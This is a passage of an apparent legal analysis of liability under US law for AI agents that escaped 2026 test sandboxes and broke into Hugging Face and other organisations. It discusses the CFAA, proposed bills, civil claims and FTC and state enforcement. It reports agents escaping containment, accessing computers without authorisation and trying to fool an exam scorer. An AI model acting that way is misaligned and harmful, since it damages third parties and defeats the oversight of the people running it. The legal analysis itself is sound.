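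Replacing "AI agent" with "employee" adds the one thing missing from the case, a person whose guilty mind a court can attribute to the employer. If Ohm had replaced "AI agent" with "test program", the same report would read more like the account of an industrial accident. We can't use his test to decide which replacement is right, because that is exactly what people disagree about.

Even the edited report might not be enough to convict OpenAI. Suppose several hundred human employees had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on a company exam. They would be guilty, but OpenAI would be guilty only if they had acted partly for its benefit. A company gets nothing useful from a falsified exam, and if it wants to know how capable its staff are, it is one of the victims. Prosecutors could answer that high scores help sell a model, but the agents were mostly trying to fool the scorer.

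Ohm does not seem to think OpenAI is guilty under existing law. He told the same hearing that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit hacking charges, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). His comparison is much stronger as an argument for changing the law. A company that gives a person's job to a model keeps the benefits of the work but becomes less exposed to criminal charges. There seems to be no good reason for that, especially when the model can do more harm in a weekend than the person could.

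### After the company knows the risk

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, thinks repeated incidents can establish the missing knowledge. He told Johnson that the first company to have such an accident could say it didn't know its model would behave like that, but after a second, third or fourth incident "we can't say that anymore".

He is right that the excuse gets weaker, because after July 2026 no developer of advanced models can plausibly claim that it never imagined an escape. But knowing that an escape might happen is different from knowing that one is happening or will happen. Awareness of a risk is usually the starting point for recklessness, and recklessness does not satisfy the CFAA's access element.

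The likelihood of another break-in therefore matters a lot, and the published figures vary enormously. Anthropic's first search found three intrusions in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, another 1,000 runs would have roughly a 2% chance of causing an intrusion. In the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, agents acted against real people or organisations in ten of 122 runs. If a developer carried out 50 more runs under the same conditions, and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one such action would be about 99%. Not all of the institute's incidents were break-ins, so the 99% figure is only an illustration, but a developer facing odds like that could hardly claim to be surprised.

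Courts sometimes treat a result as intended if a person knew it was practically certain. Kajunju's argument is strongest under that rule. A defence lawyer would reply that the operator of a huge fleet of delivery vans knows its drivers will eventually injure someone, but nobody thinks the operator intends the injuries. That reply would be reasonable for a developer that had fixed the known weaknesses and still had an accident, but much less convincing for one that had left them unfixed to avoid delaying a release.

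The order of events also matters, because knowledge counts toward guilt only if the company had it when the intrusion happened. The Australian break-in came to light after the Hugging Face intrusion, but on either of the reported dates, it happened before OpenAI learned what its agents had done at Hugging Face. Anthropic's known intrusions also took place before its July search. A company's intrusions can therefore become public one after another even if it didn't know about the earlier ones when the later ones happened.

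Of these cases, the British institute's comes closest to a true repeat. Its agents began acting against real targets on about July 25, four days after OpenAI's public admission, in an exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. But a British public body is an unlikely defendant in an American court, and an accident at another organisation is weaker evidence of a defendant's knowledge than an earlier accident of its own.

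Three hypothetical developers show roughly where the line falls:

- A developer repairs its sandbox after an escape and has independent experts test it. A model finds a new way out and breaks into a bank. The developer has almost certainly committed no CFAA offence.
- A developer stops recording its test machines' internet traffic because managers suspect the logs will show break-ins that they would have to deal with. That could well be wilful blindness, though intent would remain in dispute.
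- An engineer sees on a screen that agents are inside the bank's network and lets the run continue because the results are interesting. The engineer now knows the facts and is choosing to keep using the tool. The engineer has probably committed a crime, and so has the company.

Even the engineer would have an argument, because starting the test was lawful and criminal law seldom punishes people for failing to act. But the agents need the company's computers to run every further command, so keeping the run going looks more like continuing to use a tool than like failing to act. A jury would probably be receptive if a prosecutor argued this.

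### When a person directs the agent

None of these difficulties arise when a person tells an AI agent to break into a computer. The person intends the access and uses the agent as a tool, so it makes no legal difference who typed the commands. According to 葉, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos described a case at the September hearing in which an AI model guided an attacker into a water utility's control network and tried more than 2,800 logins. Prosecutors could charge the attacker even if every login had failed, because the CFAA also covers attempts.

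Courts dealt with self-directed software long before AI agents. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and crashed many of them. Morris argued that he had never meant to cause damage. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because, under the law at the time, prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access. Morris did not choose the individual machines, just as OpenAI did not choose Hugging Face. But he designed his program to enter computers he had no right to use, whereas OpenAI tried, with little success, to contain its agents.

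A person who avoids putting an instruction to hack in writing can still be convicted. Suppose a salesman tells an agent to get a competitor's customer list by whatever means necessary. He has not mentioned hacking, but a jury could infer that he intended it, or at least that he avoided finding out. If the agent then broke into the wrong competitor's network, he would probably still be guilty, because the CFAA requires intentional access to a protected computer but does not require that the defendant chose that computer in advance.

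According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), a June 2026 executive order directs the Justice Department to prioritize cases against bad actors who use AI agents for nefarious purposes. Mills sees the order as a sign that the government means to close the gap in the CFAA. That seems too optimistic, because an executive order can set prosecutors' priorities but can't remove an element of a crime. A developer whose test goes wrong is also not obviously a bad actor in this sense.

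### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley, a Republican, and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026, the day after the hearing. The bill would amend the CFAA to make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. It is not entirely clear whether the bill has been introduced. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes it as introduced, but LaCasse reported the next day that the senators had announced plans to introduce it. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is a separate bill.

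#### Operators

Accounts of the operator standard differ on what the operator must know to be liable. According to Mills, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. According to 葉's summary, the operator would be liable for knowing that the agent would recklessly cause such damage or loss.

If Mills is right, the bill would close most of the gap. OpenAI knew that it was running agents, so the dispute would be over whether it was reckless, and the June 27 advice and the decision to resume testing would become central evidence. Under 葉's version, prosecutors would have to prove that OpenAI knew what its agents would do, which is nearly as hard as proving intent today.

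Both versions apply "recklessly" to the agent, which is odd. Recklessness means consciously ignoring a risk, so a court would have to decide whether a model had been conscious of one. The senators presumably mean that the operator must be reckless. If so, the final wording should make that explicit, because courts tend to interpret unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour.

#### Developers

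Under the bill, a developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place against hacking and knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. "Had reason to know" is the language of negligence, which is easier to prove than recklessness. According to Roll Call, Hawley had described his plan as liability for reckless design, so either the bill goes further than his description or he was using "reckless" loosely.

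OpenAI could hardly deny knowing about its models' abilities, since the purpose of ExploitGym was to measure how well they could hack. The dispute would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable. Its lawyers could point to the sandbox, the monitoring tool and the repairs in early July. Prosecutors could respond that agents escaped through a server that OpenAI already knew they had misused, and that they were back on the internet a day after testing resumed.

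Both standards would cover a developer testing its own model, so prosecutors could choose whichever is easier to meet. If an outsider attacked with a tool such as Artex, one standard would apply to the attacker, as the operator, and the other to the company that trained the model. The attacker is already guilty under existing law, so the bill's main effect would be to expose the company to liability.

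#### Penalties and enforcers

In a news release carried by Targeted News Service, Murphy promised to make developers put safety first "or Face Prison Time". He has said that executives should be among those at risk, 葉 reports. A company can only be fined, so prison would mean convicting individuals, and executives are normally guilty only of crimes they took part in or knew about. There are exceptions. The Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that the president of a supermarket chain could be guilty of a food safety offence because he had the authority to fix a rat-infested warehouse and didn't. Congress would probably have to write a similar rule into the bill to cover the head of an AI company who never saw the alerts.

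According to 葉, the US attorney general and state attorneys general would be able to act against operators and developers, including those who attempt or conspire to commit CFAA offences. State enforcement would matter if the Justice Department were reluctant to pursue an important American company. But federal lawyers normally handle federal prosecutions, so states may be meant to bring civil cases.

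No version of the bill could make OpenAI guilty of a crime for what happened in July, because the Constitution bars Congress from punishing conduct that was not a crime when it occurred.

#### Objections

Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that supporters argue liability would give companies a stronger incentive to prevent rogue hacks. Hawley compares agents to any other product whose maker is held responsible for reckless design. Most of the other Republicans on his subcommittee were more concerned about China. Senator Joni Ernst said at the hearing that she did not want the United States to fall behind, and Senator Rick Scott made a similar point several times. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) raised the same kind of objection to Hawley's earlier AI liability bill, arguing that it would set back American AI and the economy.

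That objection to the bill is rather general. Keeping test agents off the open internet is somewhat slow and inconvenient for a developer, but it probably would not decide a technological race. A stronger, more specific objection is that the bill could burden developers that already cooperate with investigators without affecting the attackers' preferred suppliers. Attackers who use Artex mostly run Chinese models, and American courts have little practical power over the companies that train them.

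Bailey raised a different doubt, telling Johnson that it is unclear whether amending the CFAA would help, because such laws are supposed to be "technology neutral". This is a fair criticism of the bill's drafting, since a definition of "AI agent" written in 2026 may be outdated in a few years. But Congress could pursue the same aim with a technology-neutral law that makes it a crime to recklessly run any software that breaks into other people's computers. That would cover both AI agents and self-spreading programs like Morris's.

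Developers of downloadable models and security tools have more reason to worry. A company that publishes a model's weights knows that the model can hack and that users can remove its safeguards. If "reasonable safeguards" means ones that users can't remove, the bill might effectively ban the release of capable open models. Makers of legitimate tools for testing networks face a similar problem, because those tools have to be able to break in.

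Sending people to prison under a standard as vague as reasonable safeguards may also be unfair, because engineers ought to be able to find out beforehand what the criminal law requires of them. The October guidance from CISA and its partners could serve as a standard, but it is voluntary, and much of it tells companies to do things "where possible". Congress has criminalised carelessness before, including negligent pollution under the Clean Water Act. Exxon's shipping subsidiary pleaded guilty to violating that act after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989. But shipping had well-established standards of seamanship by then, while AI developers have been running tests like ExploitGym for only a few years.

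The most serious objection to the bill, which strict reporting duties also face, is that companies might stop looking for intrusions by their own models. Under the bill, Anthropic's lawyers would have had to warn the company before its voluntary search that each discovery might be evidence of a crime that prosecutors could use against it. Congress could reduce this risk by promising lighter treatment to companies that search promptly and report what they find. Without such a provision, the bill would punish careless developers more reliably than present law does, but prosecutors might hear about fewer of them.

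## Civil claims and consumer-protection enforcement against the company

A company whose model breaks into someone else's computers is more likely to face a civil lawsuit than a criminal charge, but the victim may struggle to recover its costs. Claims under hacking laws usually require proof that somebody intended or knew about the break-in. Negligence claims don't require this, but courts often reject them for purely financial harm, which is most of the harm an intrusion causes. Hugging Face does not appear to have sued OpenAI. A nonprofit and the state of California have sued OpenAI, but neither suit seeks damages for Hugging Face.

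Researchers and lawyers told WIRED that American courts have so far decided too few relevant cases to settle who is liable. The best guide for now is how courts have applied each kind of claim to older technology.

| Claim | What the victim must prove | Main difficulty for Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA civil action | A violation of the act and, usually, $5,000 in losses | No sign that anyone at OpenAI intended the access |
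| California's computer crime law | That the company knowingly accessed a computer without permission, or caused the access | No sign that anyone knew at the time |
| Negligence | A duty of care, carelessness, and harm that resulted from it | Mostly financial harm |
| Trespass to chattels | Intentional interference that harmed a computer or its operation | Intent again |
| Product liability | A defective product that caused injury or property damage | An unreleased model and mostly financial harm |
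| Breach of contract | A broken promise and resulting loss | Whether the contract covers what the agents did |

### Lawsuits under the hacking laws

Section 1030(g) of the CFAA allows anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation of the act to sue the violator. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says a claimant must show intentional access, so the intent requirement probably protects OpenAI from these suits as well as from prosecution. A civil claimant only has to show that its account is more likely than not to be true, which is a lower standard than in a criminal case. The lower standard would help if the evidence of intent were mixed, but there is no public evidence of intent.

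A lawsuit might uncover evidence of intent, because each side can demand documents from the other. But a judge can dismiss a case before that stage if the complaint doesn't contain facts that make intent plausible.

The violation must also involve one of five listed harms. Most claimants rely on losses of at least $5,000 within a year, which limits them to economic damages. The other four harms are interference with medical care, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to certain government computers. Claimants must sue within two years of the act or the discovery of the damage, which gives Hugging Face until about July 2028.

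Section 1030(g) excludes claims for the negligent design or manufacture of hardware, software or firmware. Congress added this exclusion in 2001, after laptop owners sued Toshiba under the CFAA over faulty disk controllers. It would protect JFrog, whose Artifactory software contained the flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited. OpenAI could also use it against a claim that it trained its model carelessly, since a model is arguably software. A victim would have a better chance with a claim about how OpenAI ran the agents. The exclusion doesn't affect negligence claims under state law.

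California's computer crime law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, is somewhat more favorable to victims than federal law. It has no $5,000 minimum, a court can award attorney's fees to a victim who wins, and the victim can recover the cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything. It also covers a person who "causes" access without permission, which fits a company running agents better than the federal wording does, but the company must still have acted knowingly.

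### Who is accessing the computer when an agent visits

The leading ruling on AI agents and hacking law came from Amazon's suit against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity that it did not allow such tools in its store, and sued in November 2025 under federal and California hacking law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, cancelled that order on August 4.

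The decision in *Amazon v. Perplexity* depended on how the assistant works. When a user asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the user's own browser communicates with Amazon. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's conclusion that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court held that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers, so Amazon's federal claim failed even though it had met the $5,000 requirement. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the state claim failed for the same reason.

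The court did not decide whether a user can authorise an agent that a website has banned. A 2016 Ninth Circuit ruling suggests that the website's refusal can prevail. That ruling held Power Ventures, a service that combined people's social media accounts, liable for continuing to operate on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though the users had given permission. The Perplexity judges distinguished that case without overruling it. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an alert from the law firm Ropes & Gray, warns that a court might treat Comet differently from an agent that contacts a website's servers directly rather than through a user's device.

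That description fits OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face much better than it fits Comet, because the agents ran on OpenAI's machines and no customer was directing them. If an agent is a tool, OpenAI is the obvious candidate for its user, so the ruling probably helps Hugging Face on the question of access. It doesn't help on intent, because if the agent is only a tool, the intent has to come from someone at the company. Judge John Hinderaker raised the issue at the June hearing, asking "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia.

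The ruling matters more directly to banks whose customers use agents to access their accounts. In the western states, a bank would have difficulty suing the maker of an agent built like Comet under the hacking laws. The court noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, which bind its users. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented on McCarthy's article, warns that people could face serious legal exposure for using an ordinary tool if they hadn't checked the terms of every site it visited.

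On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected Amazon's latest request on September 10 and left the August ruling in place. The lawsuit went back to the district court. The ruling concerned only a temporary order, and the judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They also left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other kinds of law, such as negligence.

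### AB 316 and the nonprofit's lawsuit

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI therefore could not defend against a California claim by saying that its agents attacked Hugging Face on their own initiative.

Under AB 316, the claimant still has to prove the rest of the case. The law expressly lets a defendant dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that others share the blame. If California's computer crime law requires knowledge and nobody at OpenAI knew, the company can raise that defense without blaming the AI. In a negligence case, OpenAI could argue that it took reasonable care. AB 316 mainly makes courts focus on what the company did, as many judges probably would have anyway.

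Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, is testing AB 316 in a suit it filed against OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29. LASST accuses OpenAI's employees or officers of causing the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The accusation will be hard to prove on the public evidence, for the same reasons as in a criminal case.

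LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice can be unfair without violating another law, so LASST has a fallback if it cannot prove such a violation. Lotz reports that LASST also objects to OpenAI's decisions to switch off cyber safeguards and to give agents tasks they could not solve as intended.

LASST must show that it itself lost money or property. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours to explaining the incident to regulators and the public, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when it let a doctors' association sue an insurer. But AB 316 refers to harm that the AI caused to the claimant, and OpenAI could argue that its agents did nothing to LASST.

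The suit seeks a court order rather than damages. The order would, among other things, forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. OpenAI could comply with that part and still have another accident like the one in July. A court could write a more useful order, such as one requiring independent checks of test environments. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

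### Negligence and the economic loss rule

Negligence is the most natural claim for an accidental intrusion because it doesn't require intent. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that legal experts expect most civil suits over rogue agents to rely on negligence. The victim would have to show that the company failed to take precautions against harm it could foresee. Each incident makes the next one easier to foresee, so a history of repeated accidents, which is a weak argument under the CFAA, is a fairly strong one for negligence.

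California law requires everyone to take ordinary care not to injure others, though courts make exceptions. Hugging Face would argue that a company running hundreds of agents trained to hack owes that care to anyone the agents could reach. This argument seems right. The two companies would then argue over the June 27 advice and the early July repairs, much as they would over "reasonable safeguards" under the AI Agent Accountability Act. OpenAI could also argue that it had no recognised standard to follow, because the federal guidance on test environments came out three months later.

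The economic loss rule is a bigger obstacle. It generally bars negligence claims for financial losses that don't result from personal injury or property damage. The rule is meant to prevent one careless act from creating almost unlimited liability. For example, after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015 drove thousands of residents from their homes, local businesses sued the gas company for lost trade. The leak had plainly cost them customers but had not damaged their property, so California's Supreme Court rejected their claims in 2019.

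Hugging Face could try to avoid the rule in two ways. First, it could argue that the agents damaged its property when they changed a code repository and ran commands on its servers. Courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property for this purpose, and a company can often restore altered data from a backup. The agents also copied far more than they changed.

Alternatively, Hugging Face could claim a special relationship with OpenAI. In 1979 California's Supreme Court let an airport restaurant sue a contractor whose slow renovation had cost it business, although the two had no contract. But the work was on the restaurant's own premises, so the contractor knew exactly who would suffer from a delay. OpenAI's test had nothing to do with Hugging Face until the agents attacked the company. A court would probably find the gas leak a closer comparison.

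A hospital would be in a stronger position. If an agent shut down its systems and a patient was injured because treatment came late, the patient's claim would not be purely financial. The rule therefore mainly excludes claims over intrusions like those in 2026, in which agents copied data and companies had to pay for investigations.

### Trespass, product liability and contract

Trespass to chattels is an old claim for interfering with someone's movable property, which courts have extended to computers. In 2003 California's Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim against a former employee who had sent critical emails to thousands of its staff, because the emails had not damaged the computers or impaired their operation. OpenAI's agents did more than send emails, since they ran their own programs on 41 servers. However, the interference must be intentional. Someone who deliberately takes a stranger's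 car commits trespass even if he thinks it is his own, but a driver who hits the car because his brakes fail does not. OpenAI's situation is closer to the driver's.

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, these rules were developed for physical products and fit AI agents awkwardly because agents are software. A more basic problem with an escaped test is that the rules apply to companies that put products on the market, and the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was not for sale. Product liability also normally excludes purely financial harm.

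The claim is more plausible when a criminal uses a commercial model. A bank that lost customer records to such an attack could easily win a judgment against the attacker but would probably never collect it, so the bank might sue the model's developer. The developer would argue that the criminal caused the harm. That defense is good if the criminal bypassed sensible safeguards, but weaker if the model had none.

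Breach of contract is the most promising claim when the two companies already have an agreement. It normally requires no intent or carelessness, and the economic loss rule doesn't block it. Ropes & Gray recounts how a contract claim helped LinkedIn against hiQ, which copied data from public profiles. LinkedIn lost on the hacking claim in the Ninth Circuit, but a district court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

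OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, and agreements for online services usually forbid customers from breaking into the system. Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI breached such a term through its agents. OpenAI could answer that the agents used other people's accounts, so its own agreement did not apply. The agreement's wording would probably decide the dispute. The organisations that Anthropic's models entered might have no such agreement with Anthropic, in which case they could not sue it for breach of contract.

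### An example with Hugging Face as the claimant

Suppose Hugging Face spent $900,000 investigating the intrusion and $300,000 rebuilding servers and replacing credentials, then lost $2 million in business from customers who no longer trusted it. These figures are invented because Hugging Face has not published its costs.

Under the CFAA, the first two items, which total $1.2 million, would count as loss. The lost business probably wouldn't, because it didn't result from an interruption of service. In a negligence claim, Hugging Face might recover nothing under the economic loss rule. If a court decided that the agents had damaged property, Hugging Face would be most likely to recover the $1.2 million. A contract claim could include the lost business if Hugging Face showed that the loss was foreseeable and that customers had left because of the intrusion. Standard terms usually limit the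 provider's liability but not the customer's, though a customer as large as OpenAI may have negotiated its own terms.

Fourteen working credentials were exposed in a public dataset. That would hardly matter under the CFAA, but in a negligence suit OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face shared the blame, because it might have found and cancelled the credentials by scanning for them. The dataset service would give OpenAI a stronger argument, because it disclosed internal secrets when agents uploaded malicious files. Hugging Face would answer that these weaknesses caused no known harm until hundreds of agents persistently searched for them.

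California juries divide fault by percentage. Suppose a jury assigned 70% to OpenAI, 10% to JFrog for the flaw in Artifactory, and 20% to Hugging Face. Hugging Face would lose its own share of the $1.2 million and recover $960,000. It could collect all of it from OpenAI, because California holds each wrongdoer liable for all the economic damages the claimant can recover. OpenAI could then try to recover $120,000 from JFrog.

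JFrog's share of the fault might easily be zero. A flaw that nobody knew about doesn't prove that a supplier was careless, and software licences usually limit a supplier's liability to its customers. A jury could also assign some fault to the users who had exposed their credentials, or to the Modal customer whose open program the agents used. In the Anthropic cases, the contractor Irregular would be another obvious candidate for a share of the fault.

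Even if Hugging Face won on every claim, it would recover little compared with the $100 million worth of computing power it requested from OpenAI, which may partly explain why it hasn't sued. Bot Mutiny reports that Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told WIRED there were "structural reasons" for Hugging Face's inaction. He may have meant that companies in the same industry depend on one another. Smaller victims would have even less reason to sue, since a case against OpenAI could cost them far more than the intrusion did.

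### Enforcement by the FTC and the states

Public agencies can act even when victims don't. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices and doesn't need to prove intent. A practice is deceptive if a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. It is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

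A deception claim would be simpler than an unfairness claim if OpenAI had promised the public that its tests were tightly controlled. To argue unfairness, the FTC could rely on its past data-security cases. In 2015 a federal appeals court accepted that the FTC could pursue the hotel group Wyndham over careless security that had let hackers steal guests' card details. But those guests were Wyndham's own customers, whereas the main victim in the Hugging Face case was a business, and the effect on consumers was fairly small. The FTC could still point to the owners of the stolen credentials and to the much greater injury that a similar escape might cause.

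The FTC confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The investigation began over the summer and the agency could issue formal demands for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarises reports by CBS and ABC. The reports did not specify which conduct the agency was examining, so the intrusions may be only part of the investigation.

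ABC noted that FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties, but the agency seldom obtains them for a first offence of this kind. It usually obtains an order first, often through a settlement, and can seek penalties if the company violates the order. An order could require outside audits of OpenAI's test environments for years, which might prevent more intrusions than a fine would.

State attorneys general have similar consumer-protection powers, and they acted earlier. In early August, Stan reported, 15 of them sent OpenAI a letter formally telling it to preserve its records of the breach. The letter did not accuse OpenAI of breaking a particular law or require it to hand anything over, but it removed any excuse for routine deletion. A company that destroys evidence after such a warning risks court penalties, and a judge may let the jury assume that the missing records were damaging to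 the company.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 for unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by assuring people that it strictly controlled its experiments while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped.

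California alleges in its lawsuit against OpenAI that AI agents escaped containment more than 80 times, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of obstructing state investigations. No court has tested these allegations.

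Unlike Hugging Face, the state doesn't have to show a financial loss of its own, and the economic loss rule doesn't stop it from seeking penalties or an order to change OpenAI's practices. The nuisance claim is weaker, because a public nuisance has to affect a whole community or a considerable number of people, and the attack was mostly on one company. Bonta will probably have to show that OpenAI's way of testing endangered the public more widely.

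The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend on how the court counted violations. Counting 80 escapes would give a maximum of $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, while counting each of the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered would give a maximum of $44 million. An order restricting how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company far more than either penalty.

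Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked for a much broader order in a lawsuit the state filed against OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, before the Hugging Face intrusion. Bot Mutiny reports that on September 28 he asked the court to block OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

### The AI LEAD Act, the CLAIM Act and strict liability

The AI LEAD Act is one of two proposals in Congress that would make AI developers easier to sue. Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced it in September 2025, before the summer's intrusions. It would classify AI systems as products so that people harmed by them could bring product liability claims. In his office's announcement, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car that injures a child.

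The comparison fits a chatbot that harms its user better than an agent that attacks a third party during a test. Classifying AI as a product would settle the old argument over whether software counts as one, but for Hugging Face to have a product-liability claim, the law would also have to cover models that nobody has sold and purely financial losses.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, released in October 2026, is closer to Hugging Face's situation. It would clarify when developers are liable for harm caused by their agents and make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Hawley's AI Agent Accountability Act would also create civil liability, by amending the CFAA.

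Much of the wider debate is about strict liability, under which a developer would pay for an intrusion by its model even if it had been careful. In an English case from 1868, a mill owner had to pay after water from his new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, although he had not been careless himself. American courts apply a similar rule to a few activities, such as blasting with explosives. A model trained to hack and then confined in a sandbox is somewhat like the reservoir, because it could cause harm if it escaped. But American courts normally reserve this rule for physical harm. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are generally unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026).

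A good argument for strict liability is that victims would not have to prove carelessness. A victim can usually prove that a model broke in, at least once the developer admits it, but the evidence of carelessness is in the developer's logs and staff messages. Strict liability would also make developers count the cost of accidents when deciding how many risky tests to run, whereas negligence depends mostly on whether they ran each test carefully. If neither company was careless, it seems fairer for the developer to bear the loss, since it chose to run the test and benefits from it.

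Opponents of strict liability worry that its cost would slow useful work and drive out small developers that can't buy insurance. This concern is stronger for downloadable models than for tests, because a company can't control what strangers do with a model it has published, but it can decide whether to connect an unreleased one to the internet. Victims might also do less to protect themselves if they expected full compensation, though a court could still reduce damages for a victim's carelessness.

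Like criminal liability, strict liability might discourage developers from looking for intrusions and from telling victims who had not noticed them. Ordinary negligence law creates some of the same incentives, so the sensible remedy is a separate duty to notify victims.

Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer, told Axios that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can cover much of what is needed. His firm has sued several AI companies, so he has a professional interest in that view. He may be right about people harmed by chatbots, but those laws offer much less to a business that has spent a million dollars investigating a break-in.

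Congress could take a middle course by presuming that a developer was careless if its model escapes a test, and letting the developer prove otherwise. OpenAI would then have to produce its records to defend itself, while a developer that had followed good practice would not have to pay. The law would also have to allow claims for purely financial loss, because otherwise Hugging Face could win on fault and still recover almost nothing.

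## Federal rules for AI agents and the bills that would add to them

No federal law written for AI agents prohibits a US company from using a badly isolated sandbox to test an agent that is good at hacking. Prosecutors and courts may be able to act after a break-in, but only under laws that Congress wrote with people in mind. Most of what federal agencies have published about agents is voluntary. The main exception came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for 19 days. Several bills would create binding duties, but none had become law by early December.

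### What binds a company now

Federal rules differ a lot in whom they bind and who can enforce them.

| Kind of rule | Example | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The CFAA, the FTC Act, export control law | Everyone the statute covers | The Justice Department, the FTC or the Commerce Department, and sometimes victims |
| Executive order | The June 2026 order on early access to models | Federal agencies | The president |
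| Contract terms | Security rules for defence contractors | Companies that accept the contract | The agency that signed it, and the Justice Department if the company lies |
| Guidance and pledges | The October guidance from CISA and its partners | Nobody | Nobody directly |

An executive order instructs agencies, so it can change a company's duties only where a statute already gives an agency power over the company. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, for example, used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and no federal requirement has replaced its reporting rule.

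Contract terms reach fewer companies, but the penalties can be severe. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly lies about its security can owe three times what the government lost, and an employee who exposes the lie can receive a share of the money. But the government's best-known purchasing rule for AI concerns bias, so a model could comply with it and still break out of its sandbox. Trump signed that order in July 2025 to keep agencies from using models with "ideological biases", according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

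### What existing law reaches and what it misses

No federal statute specifically regulates AI agents that break into computers. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list of AI bills, included only one that had become law by August 3, 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with sexual images published without the subject's consent. The closest thing to an exception is a provision in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 that directs the Pentagon to write security requirements for its AI suppliers. The provision is mainly about protecting models from theft and tampering, and it affects a company only through its contracts.

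Existing federal laws apply to the use of AI agents. The CFAA covers anyone who uses an agent to hack on purpose. Federal health privacy law requires hospitals to protect medical records from leaks by agents as well as by people. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices that involve AI, as it can against any others.

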